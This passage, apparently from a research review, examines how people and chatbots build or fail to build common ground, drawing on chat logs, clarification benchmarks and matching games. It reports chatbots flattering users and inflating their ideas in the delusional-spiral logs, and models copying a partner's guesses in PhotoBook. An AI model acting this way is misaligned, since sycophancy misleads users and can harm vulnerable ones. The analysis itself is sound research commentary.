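Listeners judged no better than speakers, and were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings and listened to recordings, estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, which was slightly too low. Knowing the intended meaning is therefore not enough to make people overestimate how often listeners understand. Keysar suggests that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear their own words are. The experiment is limited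 because speakers normally choose their own words and would avoid many of these sentences.

Later experiments found larger errors. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* quotes a study in which Chinese listeners identified a speaker's meaning 44% of the time, though the listeners thought they had done so 85% of the time and the speakers estimated 70%. American listeners who knew no Chinese also overestimated how much they had understood. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more with Spanish than with a Chinese dialect, because the closer language made them more confident. Familiar-sounding language from chatbots may have a similar effect, though these experiments did not include chatbots.

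People can fail to notice even plain incoherence. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, repeatedly crossed two unrelated conversations, so that each person temporarily received messages meant for someone else. Across two studies, between 27% and 42% of the participants did not notice. One possible reason is that conveying information accurately competes with other aims of a conversation, such as being friendly, which may lead a person to let an odd reply pass.

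### Friction in support chats

People trying to fix a broken computer have more reason to avoid misunderstandings than participants in a laboratory study. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations from a public help channel for Ubuntu, a free operating system, in which one person asked for help with a problem and another tried to solve it. Three computer science students marked instances of "conversational friction", which are disruptions caused by the two people's different beliefs about what is in their common ground. The students also rated how much progress each pair made on the problem.

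In one chat, a helper tells the asker to try a command, and the asker types the word "try" as part of it. The mistake becomes clear seven turns after the suggestion, when the computer returns the error "try command not found".

| Outcome | Chats | Chats with friction |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 59 | 64.4% |
| Some progress | 81 | 64.2% |
| Problem solved | 60 | 53.3% |

More than half of the successful chats contained friction, so people often recover from it. The abstract claims that friction and success "significantly correlate", but the paper reports no test of this. A standard test comparing the solved chats with all the others gives *p* ≈ 0.15, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

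Sarkar and colleagues also examined explicit requests for repair in 70 of the chats. The partner failed to respond to 31% of these requests where the pair made no progress, 19% where they made some and 27% where they solved the problem. The three groups had only 36, 42 and 33 requests, so this is weak evidence that answering them leads to success. Chats with friction were also longer, averaging 49 turns against 20 for chats without it. Repairs take up turns, but a longer chat also gives friction more chances to occur.

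The students often disagreed about where friction occurred. Their pairwise agreement scores ranged from 44 to 66 out of 100, even when any overlap between two marked stretches counted as agreement. The larger problem is that friction includes only trouble that has become visible, so the students would have had nothing to mark if the computer had ignored the stray "try".

### Running repairs

Patrick Healey and colleagues' "running repairs" hypothesis is a more reassuring account of human conversation. It assumes that no two people ever understand exactly the same thing by a word, so small misunderstandings are everywhere, and conversation succeeds because people keep detecting them and adjusting. According to *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report that summarises the hypothesis, "huh?" occurs about once every 84 seconds, and around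 a third of turns involve some adjustment on the fly. *Repair*, a research review, argues that people can fix such problems faster than new ones emerge and multiply.

This explains how people can hold so many versions of a concept and still get along, since they need to adjust only when a difference causes a problem. It also fits the MapTask results, in which the follower's remark about the blacksmith's ended the first misunderstanding over the meadow in one turn, without any complaint.

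Frequent repair does not by itself show that few misunderstandings go unnoticed, because "huh?" marks only the problems someone has noticed. The MapTask is better evidence, since the maps also reveal problems nobody noticed. But the task makes repair easy. The follower has to draw a line past landmarks, so a misunderstanding soon leads to an instruction that doesn't fit the map. The giver who mistook the finish for the start relied on directions and distances instead of landmarks, so fewer instructions clashed with the map and the confusion lasted longer. Keysar and Henly's listeners show another way repair can fail, since a listener who is wrong but fully confident won't say "huh?"

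Repairs may also be less reliable in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes them in its subtitle as "widely initiated but often uncompleted", and in the Ubuntu chats about a quarter of explicit requests for repair went unanswered. The low rate in the MapTask comes from people who were speaking and could interrupt at once, so people who type to each other probably do worse.

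## What logs of real conversations with chatbots show

When a chatbot misreads a request, the user may correct it, rephrase the request, start again or fail to notice. The first three leave traces that researchers can count in logs of real conversations. The users in these logs had their own goals, unlike people reading ambiguous sentences aloud in a laboratory. But a log has no equivalent of the MapTask's second map, which shows researchers what the other party had in mind.

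### Who does the work of grounding

Shaikh and colleagues counted grounding acts in three collections of English conversations. They took 110,688 messages from WildChat, whose users shared their logs in return for free use of several OpenAI models. Another 26,200 came from Bing Chat, a commercial service with millions of users that also ran on OpenAI models. Only 980 came from MultiWOZ, in which both parties were people, one of them playing an automated assistant.

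The acts fall into three groups, depending on whether a turn moves the conversation forward, deals with an uncertain meaning or responds to trouble. The examples below adapt the definitions to the party conversation.

| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn: the expected reply | The model lists three halls |
| Advancing | Acknowledgement | "I can help you plan a party" |
| Advancing | Follow-up: asks for more, building on what came before | "Can you add a vegetarian menu?" |
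| Disambiguating | Clarification | "By 'conservative', do you mean cheap?" |
| Disambiguating | Overresponse: gives more than the other party asked for | The user asks for a hall and gets a full schedule |
| Addressing | Repair | "No, I meant a cheap party" |
| Addressing | Reformulation: the same request in other words | "Plan a party that costs very little" |
| Addressing | Restart | The user opens a new chat and asks again |

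GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the messages. To check its work, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages from 30 conversations. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After they discussed the cases and labelled the messages again, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against their final labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.75 out of 1. F1 falls when a labeller misses cases or reports false ones.

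Only seven of the 108 messages were clarifications, and the model's F1 score for them was 0.67. Labelling errors distort the measured rate of an act more when the act is rare. If the model mislabelled 1% of the other messages as clarifications, those mistakes would make up about half of a measured rate of 2%.

| Share of turns | Chatbot's users | Chatbot | Human assistant's users | Human assistant |
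|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or reformulation | 23% | – | 7% | – |
| Clarification | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Overresponse | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |

(The paper splits the 23% into 18% repairs and 5% reformulations. It also says that a figure of 10.7% exceeds the rate of repair, so it may have swapped the two. The total would be the same.)

Users of chatbots clarified three times as often as the chatbots did. The chatbots clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ. When the abstract says that models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, it is therefore comparing them with users, not with human assistants. The users differed more than the assistants did, and had to correct or rephrase about three times as often when the assistant was a chatbot as when it was a person.

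The chatbots may have misread users more often, or MultiWOZ participants may have made clearer requests because they had set tasks. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult. In such a small collection, a rate of 2% is also only about ten clarifications.

The gap is wider for follow-ups. Chatbot users produced 15.6 times as many as the chatbots, while users of human assistants produced only 1.7 times as many as the assistants. Some imbalance is natural, because follow-ups include requests like "Can you make it longer?", which a user would make. But the human assistants were also there to help, and they still asked follow-ups far more often than the models did.

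The models tended to write more where a person might have asked a question, and in 45% of their turns they answered more than the user had asked. This can substitute for clarifying, since a reply with both a low budget and one with room for overruns would cover both meanings of "conservative". It also gives the user more text in which to overlook a wrong assumption. The models also overused acknowledgements such as "I understand", even in conversations where users kept making repairs.

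Some users gave up on a conversation and started another. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or rephrasing an instruction from the previous 30 minutes.

### One problem after another

A user's turn was more likely to be a repair or reformulation if their previous turn had been one. The chance rose from 12% to 30% in WildChat and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat. Successful turns also clustered, with the chance of an advancing act in WildChat rising from 32% to 47% after an earlier one.

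Shaikh and colleagues describe these failures as compounding, which suggests that one failure helps to cause the next. This may be so, since a model that has misread a request still has its wrong answer in the context when it tries again. But the figures would look much the same if some conversations were harder than others. Suppose users run into trouble on 40% of turns in a fifth of conversations and on 5% of turns in the rest. The overall rate is then 12%, and the rate after a troubled turn is 28%, even though no turn affects the next. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change the first reply in otherwise identical conversations and see whether the later trouble went away.

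For someone monitoring a chatbot, the cause matters less. A single correction is a useful warning that another is likely.

### Failures without a complaint

All these counts depend on a user noticing something and saying so, so they miss failures that users don't mention. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looks in WildChat for conversations that went wrong without any overt sign from the user. Of the failures it identifies, 79% were invisible in this sense, 9% were mixed, and about 12% were plainly visible.

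*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which reuses the earlier study's categories, describes a type of invisible failure close to semantic drift, in which the AI responds to its own interpretation instead of what the user meant. This can happen suddenly or over several turns. Signs include replies that become less relevant and specific requirements that get lost.

The 79% is not a rate of hidden misunderstanding, because it includes confident factual errors, where the user and the model may have understood the question the same way. It also leaves out misunderstandings that an outside reader would miss, such as the one in the party conversation before the total appears. To find these, researchers would have to ask users what they meant, or follow them until they acted on the answer.

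### RIFTS

To find out whether models ask questions when they should, Shaikh and colleagues turned the WildChat logs into a test called RIFTS, which contains 1,740 opening messages from real users. They built it in three steps:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to forecast what kind of act a user's next message would contain. This forecaster sees the user's current message but not the chatbot's reply.
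2. They kept opening messages for which the forecast had been correct, and chose those with the strongest forecasts in each group.
3. They removed explicit content and similar material.

The test is based on the idea that some requests lead to trouble whatever the model replies, because the user has left out too much. GPT-4o-mini labels the tested model's first reply as a clarification, a follow-up or neither.

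| What the user was likely to do next | Example | Correct reply | Average score of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | A request for a five-character blog name | Follow-up | 1.6% |
| Repair or rephrase | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarification | 2.0% |
| Disambiguate | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarification | 3.1% |
| None of these | A request to convert one type of code to another | Neither | 96.1% |

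The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, scored between about 24% and 27% overall. Picking one of the three kinds of reply at random would score 33%. A program that never asks anything is a more telling comparison. It would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 messages in the test portion call for no question, and the models were hardly distinguishable from it. All seven are now old, so the scores describe models up to early 2025.

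The right answers in RIFTS are also open to dispute, because they come from what users were likely to do next rather than from anyone's judgement of the best reply. Many people who ask what causes tailbone pain would be happy with a list of causes. A request to predict a football result is in the group that calls for clarification, partly because models without live information could not answer it, but a model that can search the web may not need to ask.

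The fourth group contains messages after which the forecaster predicted no grounding act from the user. It poses the most trouble for studying hidden misunderstanding, because if a user doesn't notice a misreading and leaves satisfied, the log looks the same as if nothing had needed clarifying. "Keep the budget conservative" could easily end up in this group, and a model that asked what the user meant would lose a point.

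### Using the forecaster as a remedy

Shaikh and colleagues then used the forecaster to decide when a model should ask the user a question. If the forecaster predicts a repair or a need to disambiguate, the software adds an instruction to request clarification. If it predicts that the user will build on the answer, the instruction is to ask a follow-up question. Otherwise the model answers as usual. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% with the forecaster and about 24% without it.

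That improvement is large, even though the forecaster was weak. Its average AUC was 0.61, meaning it ranked a message of a given type above one of another type 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, did so 51% of the time. The task is hard because the user's next turn depends on a reply that isn't included in the forecaster's input.

The test also favours the remedy, because it contains only messages for which a forecaster similar to the one guiding the model was right and unusually confident. The two forecasters were trained on different conversations, so the model could not have memorised the answers, but they were trained for the same task on data from the same source. On ordinary messages, the guiding forecaster would more often prompt an unnecessary question. RIFTS also stops at the model's first reply, so a higher score shows that the model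 asked the expected kind of question, but not whether the user answered it or got a better result.

### Did preference training make models ask less?

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 written conversations in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a donation to charity. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own reply to the conversation up to that point. Its replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up question. In the emotional-support conversations, the people giving support asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns, and GPT-3.5 did so in 11%.

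GPT-3.5 also acknowledged less than people did, whereas the chatbots in the 2025 logs acknowledged too much. At least part of this difference comes from how acknowledgement was defined. In 2023, a message counted only if it did nothing else, such as a bare "I see". In 2025, repeating part of a request before answering it could count.

To look for a cause, the 2023 team followed Mistral 7B, a small open model, through two stages of training. They first trained it to imitate sample conversations, then trained it on pairs of replies using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely. They also tested Llama 7B models that others had trained on human preferences with DPO or with PPO, which uses a separate model to score replies. The table shows the share of turns with each act in the emotional-support conversations, before and after preference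 training.

| | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, DPO | 20.0% → 16.0% | 12.1% → 19.1% | 0.5% → 0.9% |
| Llama, DPO | 15.2% → 11.2% | 16.7% → 16.1% | 2.2% → 2.1% |
| Llama, PPO | 15.2% → 12.1% | 16.7% → 14.1% | 2.2% → 2.6% |

According to the abstract, preference training reduces grounding acts. Follow-ups did become less common in all three comparisons in the table, but clarifications became slightly more common in two of the three, and Mistral's acknowledgements rose by more than half. The change in where the acts occurred was more consistent. After preference training, every model was less likely to use each act where the human had used it, and Mistral's agreement with people about where to use the acts kept falling as training went on. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training made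 the models ask in the wrong places than that it made them clarify less.

Preference training may discourage models from asking questions. Among the pairs used to train Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones, so training on them rewards a model for answering straight away. Those preferences were synthetic, but the Llama models learned from human choices and changed in a similar way.

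Later work supports this explanation. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) points out that most preference methods compare complete replies or whole dialogues, while the benefit of an early clarification may appear only several turns later, so it is unclear which earlier decision made the difference. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards models directly for clarifying, which treats the problem as one that better rewards can fix. Neither paper compares the same model before and after ordinary preference training, and the 2025 logs don't allow that comparison because they show only finished chatbots. The 2023 finding comes from two small models of that period and may not hold for current ones, whose developers may reward questions differently.

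### Logs from people who were harmed

The logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* are much longer and come from a very different group. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed people who believed that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They found participants through public advertising, word of mouth and referrals from journalists. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The final sample had 391,562 messages from 19 people's logs, with almost a third from one person's. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o.

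Because the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, the presence of delusional thinking in all 19 can't be used to estimate how common it is among users. They also didn't code logs from untroubled users for comparison, so the study can't show which of the chatbots' habits are specific to these conversations.

Five members of the team read samples of the logs and listed themes. The team reduced 53 possible codes to 28 over several rounds, each with a written definition and examples. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fitted, using the three previous messages as context. A message received a code if it scored at least 7 for that code, or at least 9 for some codes.

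| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages in the check that most human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |

These shares are averages over the 19 participants, so a short log counts as much as a long one. For the check, three human raters judged each of 560 messages. The right-hand column suggests that Gemini applied two of the codes far too often. If the raters' verdicts held for all the flagged messages, each of the lower two shares would be about 12%. Nine and thirteen messages are too few to give a corrected figure, but enough to show that 36.3% and 37.5% are unreliable.

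Gemini probably over-counted restatements, since the raters mostly agreed about what counted as one (a kappa of 0.74), although the researchers thought Gemini might have been right about one case that all three raters rejected. The raters barely agreed about what counted as grand significance (a kappa of 0.17), so the correct count for that code is unclear.

The logs are also an incomplete record of repair. When a ChatGPT user edits a message or asks for a new reply, the exported file keeps the old version as a separate branch. The researchers had to choose one branch to get a continuous conversation. Some of the discarded edits may have been repairs by users who noticed a misreading and reworded their message instead of complaining about it.

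### Restatements that enlarge a claim

A restatement in other words is fairly good evidence of understanding, as long as it adds nothing. The code for restatements excludes messages that add new content or go well beyond what the user said, so the 36.3% figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots enlarged their users' claims. The researchers report a common pattern in which a chatbot rephrased and extended an idea, praised the user and described grand implications, but they give no separate count.

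In one example, a user recalls an earlier discussion of how an AI's "inability for feeling stillness could be a bar to sentience". The chatbot offers to explore the idea more deeply, because "it's a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

The user tentatively describes a possibility that the two had discussed, without claiming that it is new or important. The chatbot doesn't change the idea, but calls it a promising line of research in two fields. It gives this assessment as a reason for its offer to continue, where a reader is less likely to examine it. If the user answers "Yes, let's", they accept the offer without challenging the assessment. Either of them could then mention "our research angle" as though they had agreed that there was one.

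A plainer restatement, such as "You're suggesting that an AI which can't feel stillness may not be sentient", would have let the user check it against what they had meant. The actual reply doesn't let them do this, because a user who recognises the idea as their own may feel that the chatbot has understood it, and may take the praise as part of that understanding.

The chatbot endorsed the idea about stillness more strongly than anyone had shown it deserved, but nothing in the exchange suggests that it misread the idea. This is closer to sycophancy than to failed understanding, though it can still produce a misunderstanding about what the two have established. Asking what evidence makes the idea important might correct that misunderstanding, but asking the user to define "stillness" would not.

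Several small enlargements could turn a speculation into a supposed discovery without the user and the chatbot ever disagreeing. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, which is consistent with this process, but the study doesn't trace how they grew from turn to turn. The mechanism would also differ from the one in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where the bot influences the user by choosing which evidence to report, because the chatbot in the exchange about stillness offered no evidence.

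## Matching games played by people and models

In a matching game, the experimenter decides what one player must describe and sees what the other player picks. Like the two maps in the MapTask, this gives researchers a record of what each party had in mind, which chat logs lack.

### Describing things that have no name

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave the matching game its standard form in 1986. A director sees a set of tangrams, abstract figures built from simple geometrical shapes, and describes them one by one. A matcher, who has the same figures in another order, arranges them to match the director's sequence. The two can talk as much as they like, and they play several rounds with the figures reordered each time. The figures have no ordinary names, so the players have to invent descriptions. Over the rounds, they need fewer words and make fewer mistakes.

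People playing matching games use fewer words through entrainment, in which partners settle on the same, usually shorter, expression for a thing. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark later called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular people about how to see an object.

The matching game gives better evidence of common ground than asking the players whether they understood each other. Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, but the game shows whether the matcher put each figure in the right position. A stranger could follow a 40-word description, but "the dancer" may pick out one figure from twelve only for someone who remembers what the pair has been calling a dancer. Correct choices or shorter descriptions alone can occur without common ground, but together they are good evidence of it.

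### Twelve baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers put people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in each role. The 89 pairs each played four rounds by typed chat without swapping roles. The director had 12 baskets to describe. The matcher had the same 12 plus four extras according to the paper's text, but the prompts number 18 candidates rather than 16. The model received everything both players had written so far.

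| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92.2% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person, GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (could be chance) |

Human pairs scored above 90% by the last round, and their conversations got shorter. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, and another used the phrase "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to an outsider. Model pairs started with higher scores than human pairs but fell to 76.6%. People with a model as director did far worse, losing 15.3 points a round, or about 46 points over the game.

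Zeng and colleagues trace that collapse to two faults. The model kept adding new wording to its descriptions, and after the first round it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. In one game, a matcher objected that a basket "was already placed". The model answered "Got it" and said the basket was also correct for the current position.

Only the new wording is clearly a failure to use common ground. A matcher who perfectly understood a description of the wrong basket would still lose the point, so some of the lost accuracy comes from the director losing track of which basket to describe. Zeng and colleagues don't report how much.

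When a person directed, the person adapted more than the model did. One director described a basket as "the front facing rabbit with red eyes", and the model asked whether it had little feet. By the fourth round the director had adopted the model's detail and was calling the basket "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the model mentioned the red eyes again, along with the feet, in its confirmation.

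The players' ratings show why it is better not to rely on asking players how well their partner understood. On a five-point scale, matchers whose model director had led them to such poor scores rated their partner's understanding at 3.2 on average. Directors with a model matcher gave an average of 2.6, although their accuracy had not clearly fallen. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but the ratings did not reflect the collapse in accuracy with model directors.

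### What word overlap measures

Zeng and colleagues also measured how far each description reused the words of the previous round's description of the same basket:

overlap in round *i* = content words in round *i* that also appear in round *i* − 1 ÷ all content words in round *i*

Content words are words such as "tall" and "handle", as opposed to "the" and "with". Suppose a director describes an item in round 1 as a "tall brown wicker basket with small loop handles", which has seven content words. The table gives two possible descriptions for round 2.

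| Description in round 2 | Content words | Also in round 1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall hamper with loop handles" | 4 | 3 | 3/4 = 75% |
| "Tall brown wicker basket with small loop handles near the rim" | 8 | 7 | 7/8 = 88% |

The longer description scores higher on overlap, although the shorter one looks more like entrainment. This is roughly how the model pairs kept their overlap at 60% or more, compared with over 50% for human pairs. The model directors used about 446 content words, or 37 per basket, in both the first and last rounds. Zeng and colleagues recognise the problem and interpret overlap only together with length.

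Even then, the formula uses only the director's words, and the same person is the director throughout. A director could score 100% with no matcher in the chat room. The formula also doesn't account for which basket the matcher has in mind, so two people who mean different baskets by "the bucket with the dark handle" will score perfectly as long as they repeat it. A pair that replaced "grey one with red eyes" with "scary rodent" would score zero, even if both knew which basket it was.

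### The same game with reasoning switched on

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". In the main experiment, they turned off the model's reasoning (the working it can write out before replying) so that it would answer promptly. They then ran a few model pairs with reasoning on.

| Reasoning | Accuracy in rounds 1 to 4 | Content words in descriptions, round 1 → 4 |
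|---|---|---|
| Off (main experiment) | 92.2%, 90.1%, 84.4%, 76.6% | 446 → 446 |
| Low | 100%, 91.7%, 100%, 91.7% | 422 → 355 |
| Medium | 91.7%, 91.7%, 100%, 91.7% | 361 → 540 |
| High | 91.7%, 91.7%, 83.3%, 100% | 663 → 327 |

The researchers see no evidence of common ground here because accuracy did not rise steadily. But a pair that starts by placing 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets correctly has almost no room to improve. The steady decline, the most striking part of the main result, is absent here. With high reasoning, both signs of entrainment even appear by the last round: the descriptions are half as long, and every basket is in the right place.

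None of these results is strong evidence, because Zeng and colleagues ran each setting at most twice and a single basket is worth 8.3 points. Even the shortened descriptions averaged 27 content words per basket, and the whole conversation shrank only from 1,981 words to 1,809. The finding is well supported for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. It remains unclear whether reasoning helps a model build common ground or only keep track of its place in the list.

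The instructions may also have encouraged long messages. On every turn, the director had to list the features that set the basket apart, and the matcher had to ask a question to distinguish it from similar baskets or confirm a feature. A simpler prompt cut the first round from about 1,355 words to 1,055. But the count rose to 1,173 in the fourth round, and accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, so the elaborate prompt explains some of the length but not why the messages didn't get shorter.

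Pairs of different models did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 played with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 62.5%, again over one or two runs. Two copies of a model may succeed partly because they describe and interpret pictures in similar ways, which requires no shared history.

### Overlap between players who never met

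Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the overlap depends on that history in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 models, with high reasoning, play a tangram game that 42 human pairs had played earlier. The models found the target in 95% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for the people, and used about 129 words a round, compared with about 21.

Wang and colleagues then built pseudo-pairs from the transcripts by matching a round from one pair with a round in which a different pair described the same figure at a similar stage of the game. Both speakers in a pseudo-pair have described the figure before, but never to each other. If overlap comes from a shared history, it should be lower in pseudo-pairs than in real pairs.

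Among people, real pairs shared more vocabulary than pseudo-pairs. Among the models, overlap stayed close to its maximum, and the difference between real pairs and pseudo-pairs could have been due to chance. The models' shared vocabulary can therefore be explained without interaction between partners, since two copies of GPT-5 looking at the same figure will produce much the same words. Wang and colleagues call the comparison a diagnostic check, not a causal test, because the matched rounds differ somewhat in length. All the model games also used pictures from a single human session.

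### Right answers from copied guesses

Accuracy can also be misleading. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) used a game called PhotoBook in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*. Each player has three photographs to label "common" or "different", and the two must talk to find out which ones they both have. A pair can earn 18 points over three rounds.

| Pairs | Points out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
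|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 came fairly close to the human score, but part of its score came from copying. The models sometimes revealed their guesses in the chat, and the partner then changed its own to match. If both players' correct answers run in the same order, such as common, different, common, copying earns full marks without any comparison of photographs. The orders often match because both players must have the same number of common photographs, and they did in 56 of the 150 rounds that Imai and colleagues examined.

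In those rounds, GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.10 points more, out of a possible six, than in rounds where the correct answers differed. For people, the gap was under 0.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses cut its gap to 0.26, which supports copying as the explanation. Imai and colleagues call this copying sycophantic. The models used their partner's guess in place of evidence about the photographs, so their answers could match even when they had never worked out what they shared.

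### People paired with models

Zeng and colleagues' model pairs got worse with practice, but the model pairs in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) got better. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues used GPT-5 with low reasoning. The players took turns as director with the same ten tangrams, for 50 turns in five blocks. The matcher chose a figure after a single description, and both players then learned which figure was the target and which one the matcher had chosen.

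| Pair | Accuracy, first block → last | Words per description, first block → last |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | About 30 by the last block |

Several differences could explain the contradiction. Jones and colleagues' models reasoned, got feedback on every turn and had no sequence of positions to keep track of. Zeng and colleagues' trials suggest that reasoning explains some of the contradiction. Feedback may matter more, because when a model repeats its 56-word description almost unchanged, its partner can find the same text earlier in the conversation next to the correct answer. The models are then using their history, though differently from the way people use theirs.

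Jones and colleagues also found twice as much word overlap in model pairs as in human pairs by the last block, but their measure gives higher scores to players who never shorten their descriptions. It divides the number of words that two descriptions share by the total number of different words across the two. In the tall hamper example, this gives 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, while the other formula gives 75%. A six-word description taken entirely from a twelve-word one can't score more than 50%.

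In both experiments, people did worse with a model than with each other. Jones and colleagues found that human pairs used analogies, such as "the ice skater", in 68% of their descriptions. Model pairs did so in 5%, and mostly listed shapes or mixed the two styles. In a second experiment, they told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 then wrote descriptions as short as those of human pairs. Their accuracy improved slightly, but both accuracy and overlap remained well below those of human pairs.

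Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions used short descriptions and achieved high accuracy. For example, they could shorten "leaping dancer" followed by a list of shapes to "leaping dancer". This result was exploratory, and the prompt included an instruction to shorten descriptions, but it is some evidence that models can form short shared expressions. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models to form such expressions, though the models still did so less well than people do.

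Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of a model do this, and two people mostly do too. Zeng and colleagues' mixed-model pairs did poorly, which fits the idea, although neither experiment tests it directly. The model's more human style did affect whether people thought it was human. Of those who played with the instructed version, 59% thought their partner was human, compared with 12% for the default version, but these pairs were still less accurate than human pairs.

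### When the director can't see the result

Players in these games learn their scores, unlike people doing many other tasks. The benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues is closer to those tasks. A helper sees a target pattern of four patterned tiles and tells a worker how to build it from a set of 24. In half the games, the helper also sees snapshots of the worker's progress. Forty people, half as helpers and half as workers, each played four puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

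Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the work. They did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition, even though the same pieces reappeared. One helper told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

Earlier studies had found that people talk more when they lose the shared view, because they have to check in words what they can no longer see. Poelitz and colleagues found the opposite in games where a person was the helper and the model was the worker. Without the shared view, the helpers made fewer repairs and the model asked for fewer clarifications. Most messages were acceptances, such as "done, what next?" The pairs made more mistakes but voiced fewer doubts, as would be expected if they misunderstood each other without noticing.

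Part of the cause may be that asking the model questions achieved little. When a worker without a shared view asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and gave the next instruction, instead of asking the worker to describe the board. The study had no human pairs playing the same puzzles, so the comparison with people relies on earlier experiments. It also had only ten people in each combination of role and view.

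The players' shared vocabulary was small, and it shrank when the helper could see the work. Most of what people and the model shared came from people adopting the model's terms. The software gave each tile a number that only the model could see at first. Once the model had mentioned the numbers, some helpers began to use them, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". Players who use numbers don't need to agree on what counts as a spiral or a checkerboard, if the person remembers which tile each number belongs to.

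### Users who pick up the model's words

People also take up a model's wording in ordinary chats. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured this in WildChat conversations across eight languages. A word's score is the chance that a reply contains it when the previous message did, minus the chance that any reply contains it. If users put "budget" in 10% of their messages overall, but in 24% of their replies to messages containing it, the score is 0.14.

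For common nouns in English, the chatbot scored 0.44 when responding to users, about three times the users' average when responding to the chatbot. People responding to other people scored between 0.10 and 0.13 in two other collections. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones may behave differently. Blevins found no consistent rise or fall over the turns of a conversation, but cites a study of GPT-4o in which users grew closer to the model in their use of personal pronouns.

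These scores can't show shared meaning, because they measure only whether words are repeated. In the party conversation, every repetition of "conservative" would count as convergence. A shared topic can also raise the scores, since both participants in a conversation about code will use the word "function".

People may repeat a partner's words because they expect to be misunderstood. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review experiments in which people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as basic than as advanced, although it behaved identically in both cases. People also reused words more with children and non-native speakers. Wu and Cai expect the effect to be weaker with current language models, which people don't generally regard as poor users of language. Where the effect occurs, a user who repeats the model's wording is showing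 doubt about being understood.

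## Tests with simulated users whose requests unfold or change

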